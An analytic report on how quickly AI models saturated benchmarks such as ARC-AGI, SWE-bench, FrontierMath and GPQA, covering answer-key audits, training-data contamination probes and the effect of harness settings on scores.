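Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data. Their reasoning mentions Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and used up its moves testing rules the game did not have.

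Success on a level could also mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to win anyway, but the second required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, but the scores don't show that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In a game with mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring and then went back to considering Tetris and Pong.

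Opus 4.8, the next model to set a record, already did some of this better. ARC Prize said at the time that the model read the games as objects and systems rather than pictures, and that it succeeded on early levels. It scored 1.5%, so it rarely got much further.

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an even more compact shorthand, in which Astra recorded the position of each object, what each button did, and the moves it still had to make, in order. Opus 4.7's reasoning about the paint game contained the facts but no plan of this kind.

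ARC Prize has not published how often the old failures still occur in these two models, but the scores provide some evidence. A system can get at most 20% on a five-level game if it completes only the first two levels, and at most 40% if it completes three. Astra could average 62.7% only by finishing the later levels of many games, which it could not have done with a false idea of how they worked. There is less evidence on whether the models still mistake new games for familiar ones. This may have become rare, or the models may just abandon the comparison sooner.

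ARC Prize found that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has grasped the rules. The score for a level is therefore close to all or nothing, which helps explain why the total rose so quickly after models began to grasp the rules. Before the launch, ARC Prize staff had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could win.

### Why the climbs became shorter

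ARC-AGI-1 took more than five years to reach 50%, ARC-AGI-2 took nine months and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five. But most of the five years was time spent waiting for a general model to reach 10%. The climb itself has shortened less. The odds of success rose by a factor of between 50 and 65 over each of these stretches:

| Test | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 14%, June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 90.5%, December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 18 months |
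| ARC-AGI-2 | 15.9%, July 2025 (Grok 4) | 92.5%, July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8%, July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 81.2%, November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4 months |

Models were more capable when each later test came out, but they did not start with higher scores. They began at a few percent on ARC-AGI-2 and at under half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize designs each test around what current models cannot do.

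More capable models may still have been closer to success than their scores suggested. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% overall, but it could win some of the games when the Duke harness gave it better tools for reviewing its own moves. By 2026 developers had also trained their models extensively as agents, especially for programming, and exploring an unfamiliar codebase requires some of the same habits as playing an unfamiliar game. Once reasoning models existed, the first successes on a new reasoning test no longer took years.

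General capability cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on the two newer tests do not move together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% against 90.4%, but much lower on ARC-AGI-3, at 7.8% against 30.2%. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Anthropic's ARC-AGI-2 score at high effort rose from 72.1% to 88.3%, which roughly tripled the odds. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose by a factor of 28.

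The other possible explanation is that developers trained their models for this kind of task, and for the grid puzzles the evidence is fairly strong. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material, whether or not Google intended it.

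It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model can repeat this until it has practised on millions of puzzles similar to the hidden ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both grid tests. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* likewise reports that AI labs tune their systems to ARC.

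The contests show that such preparation alone can produce high scores. Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter model beat much larger general models from a few months earlier, and in 2026 the best offline entry came within five points of GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. A high score on the grid puzzles therefore doesn't require much general ability, and general models' gains on ARC-AGI-2 may overstate how much they improved at learning new rules.

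The evidence that developers prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3 is weaker, but it is still plausible that they did. They had time, because ARC Prize released three of the games for a trial contest in July 2025, eight months before the launch. The winner, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The best entry in the full 2026 contest reached 72.56%, so software built for these games can do well on ones it has never seen.

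ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, while The Decoder names targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. Both can be true, because practice on many invented games might teach a model to explore and test its ideas, which would help on other tasks. The size of the jump relative to ARC-AGI-2 suggests that Anthropic's training included something close to these games. But models also improved very quickly on unrelated tests over the same months. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the odds of success rose about 14-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and practice on games can hardly explain that.

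The three intervals probably became shorter for somewhat different reasons. The long wait for high scores on ARC-AGI-1 ended when reasoning models arrived. Practice on generated puzzles then likely sped up the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. Faster general progress, and perhaps practice too, helped raise ARC-AGI-3 scores, and that benchmark's nearly all-or-nothing levels made the rise steeper.

### The crossing dates

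The table uses raw scores. ARC-AGI-1 needs no correction for the ceiling, because 98.5% is very close to 100%, and nobody has established a ceiling below 100% for the other two tests. The dates for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 cover general models and systems that use them, but not contest entries. The generations are those of OpenAI's models, because they have scores on all three tests.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) |
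|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the test | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| 10% | June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | July 2025 (Grok 4) | July 2026 (Claude Opus 5) |
| 50% | December 2024 (o3 preview) | December 2025 (Poetiq's system, GPT-5.2 Pro) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 90% | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not reached by November 2026 (81.2%) |
| Months from release to 10% | 55 | 4 | 4 |
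| Months from 10% to 50% | 6 | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Months from 50% to 90% | 12 | 7 | More than 2 |
| OpenAI generations from 10% to 50% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI generations from 50% to 90% | 3 or 4 | 3 | More than 2 |

On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's first model above 10% was o1-preview, in September 2024. Next came o3, followed by GPT-4.5 (if it counts as a separate generation), GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's models passed 10% with GPT-5 Pro, 50% with GPT-5.2 and 90% with GPT-5.6. On ARC-AGI-3, they passed both 10% and 50% in a single step, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%.

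Some of these dates depend on what counts as a model's score. If only models on sale count, the released o3 was the first to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1, in April 2025, four months later than the date in the table. Contest entries passed 10% on that test as early as 2020. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, less than six months after the test came out and less than two months after the first score above 10%.

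## Audits of the tests and comparisons with fresh tasks

Top models now score 95% or more on MATH, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and the first two ARC-AGI tests. These scores could be misleading, because wrong answer keys and faulty grading programs lower them and seeing the answers in training raises them. Researchers look for faulty tasks by auditing a test, rechecking its tasks one by one. To find out whether models have seen the answers, they test the models on new tasks or on tasks that no developer has seen.

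### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. When progress later slowed at around 80%, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

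In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details missing from the issue. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue doesn't give that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover more than the issue describes. The human fix for a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, repaired three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the model gets a description of only one. The other seven tasks have assorted faults.

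Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. If all 82 had been unsolvable, the highest possible score would have been 418 out of 500, or about 84%, which is close to the best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones o3 had trouble with. o3 solved the other 362 reliably, but they could still have the opposite fault, tests so lax that a bad fix passes, which an audit of failures would not find.

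### How models solved flawed tasks

One explanation is that the models remember the solutions, because the tasks come from public code and AI developers train their models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called edit_only in Django, a web framework, although the issue doesn't explicitly include this requirement. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the statement that Django had probably added such a setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might have remembered that too, so it is hard to separate knowing the software from knowing the answer.

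OpenAI then checked how much models from three companies remembered about the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded how much task-specific information the three models revealed. For the most serious cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

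All three models reproduced original fixes or details of task descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change for one Django issue when given a phrase from it, including the condition the programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

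This is strong evidence that the tasks were in the training data, but weaker evidence of how much that affected scores. GPT-5 had many turns to draw out what a model remembered, and models don't get that prompting during the benchmark. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of tasks each model remembered, but it says models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, because they had information that the vague descriptions left out.

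A model can also pass some flawed tasks without remembering them. The name get_annotation is not hard to guess, since the same tests import a function called get_visibility. A careful model working on the SymPy function might find and fix the other two bugs. Lax tests explain far fewer of the passes, because most of the 82 tasks had tests that were too strict. Memory probably better explains passes that required an exact name, and skill those that required thoroughness, but OpenAI's figures don't show how many passes came from each.

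The flaws cannot account for the high scores, however. Even if Opus 5 had passed all 82 flawed tasks from memory, it would still have passed 403 of the other 418, or 96%. It may have remembered some of those fixes too, and SWE-bench Pro provides the best evidence on this. OpenAI's probe found that contamination was much rarer and milder on Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 13 on Pro and 8.5 on Verified. If memory had driven the gains on Verified, the rise on Pro should have been smaller.

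### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI audited all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents opened each project, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis, and they counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share may be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

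Some broken tasks are easier than they should be, so subtracting the full 30% sets the ceiling too low, at 70%. The agents judged that 4.1% of the tasks were broken mainly because their tests checked too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers put that share at 9.4%. Excluding these tasks leaves between 170 and 180 with faults that make them harder, and raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% by solving 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of the harder ones. Lax tests could also have added up to nine points to any model's score.

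The rise on sound tasks would be smallest if the first models' 23.3% came entirely from those tasks and Fable 5 passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken. Fable 5 would then have solved 338 of the 482 sound tasks, or 70%, compared with 35% for the first models. The odds of success would still have risen more than fourfold. The real factor is probably much closer to 13, because the first models must have passed some broken tasks too.

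The same models score lower on newer coding tests. In OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 scores 73.7% on DeepSWE, 53.4% on the main part of FrontierCode and 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These scores show that a model can saturate Verified and still fail many programming tasks. They don't prove that 97% on Verified was inflated, because the newer tests may be harder.

### The audit of FrontierMath

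Errors in FrontierMath went unnoticed for longer. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews that Epoch AI ordered for a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flags. According to Epoch AI, the second version, released a month later, corrected 123 problems and dropped 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and dropped 7 in Tier 4. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, about eight times the rate in the earlier sample.

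Most of these errors were small, but they made the expected answer wrong or the question unanswerable as written. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a wording mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but their answer did not match the key.

Epoch AI now puts the ceiling for Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version at about 57%, so the 29% that GPT-5 scored in October 2025 was already about half of what a model could get. The raw score reached 50% only in March 2026. Errors in the test therefore made models appear to reach the halfway point about five months late, and the models were much closer to the top than people thought.

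AI-assisted audits are biased toward finding errors where a model disagrees with the answer key, and they can miss wrong answers that the models share. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) presents a new set of mathematics questions, in which an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3. During later testing rounds they corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The question authors made these changes themselves, which limits the bias, but such corrections nearly always raise the scores of the models involved.

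### Held-out and new mathematics problems

OpenAI has access to only part of FrontierMath, which allows a direct test for contamination. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (50%). Epoch AI found no evidence that the model was overfitted to the problems OpenAI could see. Training on those problems should have made the model score higher on them than on the held-out ones. If both groups were equally hard, a gap this large in favour of the held-out problems would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the held-out problems may be easier. A difference in difficulty could hide a small advantage from access, but probably not a large one.

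Later results are more convincing. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the repaired Tier 4, and Anthropic never had access to the problems. Nearly all of the rise in FrontierMath scores therefore remains after both checks.

The First Proof project tested models on research problems that mathematicians in many fields wrote for the occasion, and paid experts to grade the proofs, according to Scientific American. Four systems took part, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three from university groups. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system solved 6 of the 10 problems.

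GPT-5.5 had scored about 75% on the repaired Tier 4. The 60% score on First Proof's ten problems has a sampling error of about 15 points, so the two results are compatible. First Proof is also stricter, because its graders read whole proofs, while FrontierMath's program checks only the final answer. The First Proof score therefore gives little reason to think memorization inflated the Tier 4 scores.

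Epoch AI's Erdős problems were all still open in August 2026, so current models cannot have memorised their solutions. GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on them is stronger evidence that the problems are hard than that Tier 4 is contaminated, since Thomas Bloom, who chose the problems, estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre by then.

Changing the numbers in a problem is an easier way to make it new. *UGMathBench* (2025) does this for undergraduate mathematics, so that a memorised answer to one version is wrong for the others. Its error analysis covered 100 problems on which OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least one of three versions. The model failed all three versions of 56 problems. On the other 44, it got 69 of the 132 versions right, so a test with a single version of each problem would have counted roughly half of those 44 as solved. Calculation slips were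 the most common kind of error in the sample, so the inconsistency does not necessarily indicate memorisation.

New versions of problems introduce new errors, so a drop in scores on rewritten problems can be partly due to bad rewriting. About 2.7% of UGMathBench's questions are unusable, often because they refer to variables from an earlier problem. *VeRA* (2026), which generates harder variants of mathematics problems, has a model judge each answer before accepting it. The model sees the proposed answer twice and altered answers three times, in shuffled order, and has to classify at least four of the five correctly. On 50 competition problems that people had also judged, this rule accepted one bad item and rejected three good ones. Requiring five correct classifications let in no bad items but rejected 14 good ones.

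### Error estimates for GPQA and MATH

Estimates of the error rate in GPQA Diamond start at about 3.5%. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), experts checked the questions and marked 7 of the 198 as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics to find questions where the pattern of many models' answers suggests that the key is wrong, and it flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA questions it covered. One of them asks which errors in genomics are hardest to spot. The answer in the key is "3 and 4", while the leading alternative among the models was "2, 3 and 4". The six are only suspected errors, since the study treats GPQA's key as correct because people outside the field can't judge it.

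Other estimates are higher. LabIndex, a website that summarises benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary, puts the share at up to 12% across GPQA and two other tests, and says that top models reach about 98% on cleaned versions. The summary is a weak source, and 12% is hard to reconcile with scores on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, missing only eight questions. If 12% of the answer keys were wrong, it would have had to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least 16 questions.

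The eight misses are close in number to the seven questions the experts marked. A model that had memorised the answer key would have matched the key's wrong answers too, so the result fits a model that works out most of its answers. Only a question-by-question comparison could confirm this. On the evidence so far, the rise in GPQA scores holds up, and errors in the answer key explain a good part of the few points separating the top models from 100%.

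The errors also affect the dates when models passed each mark. With a ceiling of 96.5%, the 90% mark is a raw score of 89.4%, which models still passed between July and December 2025. With a ceiling of 92%, the 90% mark drops to 85.3%, which Grok 4 passed in July 2025. The 50% mark drops to 58.5%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in June 2024, three months before o1.

For MATH, the published figures are less specific. *ASyMOB* (2025) puts wrong labels and formatting errors in mathematics benchmarks at up to 5 to 10%. A person can easily see past some of these errors, but a grading program can't. For example, one answer in OlympiadBench, another competition test, has a stray comma between a fraction and a square root, which keeps a program from recognising the correct expression. The error rate on the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI uses must be lower, because o4-mini matched the key on 98.2%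 of them. The dates are the same for any ceiling from 95% to 100%, because the jump to o1 in September 2024 crossed 90% of the ceiling in every case.

Contamination could have raised MATH scores, because the problems and answers have been public since 2021 and any recent model could have seen them. But scores have also risen on FrontierMath's private problems, which are far harder, so it is implausible that memorization produced most of the rise on MATH.

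### ARC-AGI and the Witness puzzles

ARC Prize had people try its grid puzzles to check how high a score was possible. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). At least two untrained people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, so neither test should have many impossible tasks.

Private tasks protect a test against memorised answers, but models can still practise on similar puzzles, which probably helped them on both grid tests. Chollet and colleagues can't tell how many points this practice added, so the scores are good evidence only that models can solve this type of puzzle.

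Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, provides an outside check on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. On Witness, The Decoder reports, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

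Ning said this pattern fits training on data for a particular genre of game, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did make broader gains on Witness, but they were much smaller.

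By then their positions were fairly close. They still disagree about how much of the 30.2% would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of games, and a few Witness games cannot settle that. Kamradt's objection is strongest on the single bad game, but it does not explain why Opus 5 led Fable 5 by about ten points on one test and tied with it on the other. Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is probably specific to that format, and models' general ability to handle new games has risen more slowly than their scores.

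### A renewed security test

The largest published gap between an old test and a new version comes from cybersecurity. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models' training data had included information about these vulnerabilities, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and Sol 5.5%.

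The two scores may not measure the same thing. For the new set, OpenAI counts how often a model runs code of its choice, but the announcement doesn't explain how the original set was scored. A score of 39.0% on 20 vulnerabilities would be 7.8 successes, so the figure must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit. OpenAI also warns that some of the flaws may not allow such an attack, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. A limit of 300 turns lowered Sol's score, which reached 11.5% with fewer limits.

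The drop from 100% to 39.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how much memory helped. The comparison between models is more useful. On the new set, Astra's odds of success were about five times Sol's after allowing for the turn limit, so the newer model was clearly better on flaws that neither had seen in training. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. On SRE-Bench, another new test, in which a model must work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and Sol 55.9%.

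### How the crossing dates move

The table shows when the frontier score passed 50% and 90%, with and without adjusting for the errors that the audits found. Both sets of GPQA dates are corrected for guessing. For SWE-bench Verified, a ceiling of 84% means that the 50% and 90% marks correspond to raw scores of 42% and 75%.

| Test | 50% before | 50% after | 90% before | 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
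| MATH | June 2022 | June 2022 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| GPQA | September 2024 | June or September 2024 | December 2025 | July to December 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | December 2024 | By October 2024 | April 2026 | September 2025 to April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | November 2025 to March 2026 | November 2025 to March 2026 | Not reached | June 2026 at the earliest |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | March 2026 | October or November 2025 | Not reached by July 2026 | Not reached by July 2026 |
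| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | June 2026 | January or March 2026 | June or September 2026 | June or September 2026 |

The date when models reached 90% on the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a range because models also passed some flawed tasks. The simple calculation, which assumes they passed none, gives September 2025, when the top entry on the official leaderboard scored 76.8% overall. But that system solved 90% of the 418 sound tasks only if it passed seven or fewer flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% in November, could have passed up to 28 flawed tasks and still reached 90% on the sound ones. For comparison, GPT-5.2 passed 31 flawed tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's overall score of 93.9% in April 2026 guarantees at least 90% on the sound tasks, however many flawed ones it passed.

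On GPQA, the corrections move the dates of reaching 50% and 90% in the same direction, so the climb between them takes about as long as before, 13 months instead of 15 if the ceiling is 92%. On SWE-bench Verified, it takes between 11 and 18 months, compared with 16 before the corrections. The correction makes a bigger difference on FrontierMath. Without it, Tier 4 appears to go from 50% to 90% in three months or less, because the raw score jumped when Epoch AI repaired the problems. With it, the climb takes between three and eight months.

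## Reruns of one model with other settings and repeated attempts

The score records compare different models, often run with different software and settings. When researchers rerun one model and change only the conditions, any difference in the score comes from the conditions or from chance. Repeated runs under the same conditions also show whether a model solves the same tasks every time, which can't be seen from an average score.

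### What a model can remember during a game

On 29 July 2026, five days after Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI published a rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness. After OpenAI changed two settings, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as many output tokens.

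Both settings affect what the model can remember. The standard harness keeps a record of the moves and any notes in Sol's replies, but discards the private reasoning Sol does before each move, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI's "retained reasoning" setting keeps the earlier reasoning in the conversation. The standard harness also deletes the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. The other setting, "compaction", replaces a long history with a summary.

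Together the settings multiplied the odds by about 4. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but only Opus 5's score comes from the hidden games. Sol's standard score on those games was 7.8%. If the changed settings multiplied its odds by 4 there too, it would score about 25%, still behind Opus 5.

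OpenAI had an interest in the result and reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, separated their effects for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The harnesses differed in how they handled old moves, whether they prompted the model to write notes for itself, and whether they kept its private reasoning.

| Old moves | Invitation to write notes | Private reasoning kept | Mean score |
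|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (standard harness) | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36 |
| Summarised (provider's harness) | No | Yes | 72 |

Summarising old moves instead of deleting them closed 86% of the gap between the standard harness and the provider's. Gemini could do well without its old reasoning if it had a summary and kept notes. When it was not prompted to write notes, its performance depended much more on that reasoning.

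The exact shares are uncertain because Lencevicius counted only one run per game and harness, and two runs of the standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. The four games were also ones where the provider's harness was already known to help a lot. The large gain from summaries is more certain because summaries helped in all four games, although only slightly in one.

Lencevicius also built an artificial test to find out when forgetting matters. An agent sees a fact early in a task and needs it much later, after the harness has deleted that part of the history. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna succeeded in all 200 tasks when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up and in none when it could not.

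This may explain why a simple harness works well on SWE-bench, where a model can reopen any file it has forgotten. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model has to repeat an experiment to see its result again, and the extra moves lower its score.

The effect also accumulates over a game. In ARC Prize's published runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash cleared 47 of the 50 early levels it reached with the provider's harness, and 39 of 47 with the standard harness. On the fourth and later levels, it cleared 63 of 75 with the provider's harness and 15 of 26 with the standard one. At both stages, the odds of clearing a level were 3 to 4 times as high with the provider's harness. Since a player must clear each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more, a steady advantage per level becomes a large difference in the final score.

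### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and six effort settings

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and with one it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for retained reasoning and compaction. It tested the model with each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, from none to maximum.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
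|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. On games it solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

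With the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, multiplying the odds by about 8. More thinking before each move probably makes up for some of the lost memory, because the model can work out the rules again more carefully. With the adapter, the model had little lost memory to make up for, and the scores hardly changed.

Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance plays some part, but the gap is almost 18 points and each score is an average over 55 games. Even if every game varied as much as the one Lencevicius ran twice, two such averages would typically differ by only about 5 points. Astra may have done better with reasoning off because it put its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may have thought privately and lost the results.

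### A neutral harness or the conditions of everyday use

ARC Prize uses one minimal harness so that scores reflect the models and not the software around them. The harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to work with this setup.

OpenAI replied that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that the standard harness uses settings its customers rarely encounter. The company trains its models with retained reasoning, and both features are on in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

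François Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but said general settings available to every customer were fair. He said that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but that he could accept this if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

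Both sides have a good case, because the Provider Adapter better shows what people can already do with a model, while the standard harness is better for measuring progress between models, since older models have scores on it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

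On that comparison, the new model multiplied the odds by about 20. At maximum effort, changing the harness multiplied Astra's odds by about another 40 and Sol's by about 4. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not remove the harness effect, because a model that draws better conclusions from a game loses more when the harness discards them.

Part of a very low early score may therefore be due to the harness, and models can first succeed earlier than the recorded scores suggest. On ARC-AGI-3, the date a model first passed 10% would probably change only slightly. With the two settings, Sol would have passed 10% on 9 July 2026, about two weeks before Opus 5 did. GPT-5.5's 0.43% would still have been under 2% if its odds had also risen fourfold, so the harness lowered scores only slightly in the spring.

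The shift could be larger at higher scores. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia, so a model released in July could complete the games about as well as Astra did in September. Chollet's rule would exclude that result if Nvidia built the harness specifically for these games.

SWE-bench is an older case with a longer delay. GPT-4 Turbo was released in November 2023 but didn't pass 10% until April 2024, when SWE-agent came out. The model was capable of that score about five months before the software needed to reach it existed.

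### Returns to longer thinking

ARC-AGI-1 provides an earlier measurement of accuracy against thinking time. The o3 preview's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet, whom Willison (2024) quoted. That multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Since a 172-fold increase is between seven and eight doublings, each doubling of computation raised the odds by only about 11%.

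The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* report that models' scores typically level off as thinking time grows. Astra's scores with the standard harness follow this pattern, rising 16 points from medium to high effort and 3 points from extra high to maximum.

Extra thinking therefore helps most when a model is already close to solving a task. It could move the date of a crossing by a model release or so, but it could not have raised 2024 models to 2026 scores. The step from Sol to Astra multiplied the odds by 20. At the rate o3 improved with more computation, the same gain would take nearly 30 doublings of computation, an increase of several hundred million times.

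### What happens when a model tries again

When a model attempts each task several times, researchers count the tasks it solves at least once, which shows what it can do, and the tasks it solves every time, which shows what a user can depend on. Even if the attempts are independent, neither number can be calculated from the average score alone, because some tasks are much easier for a model than others.

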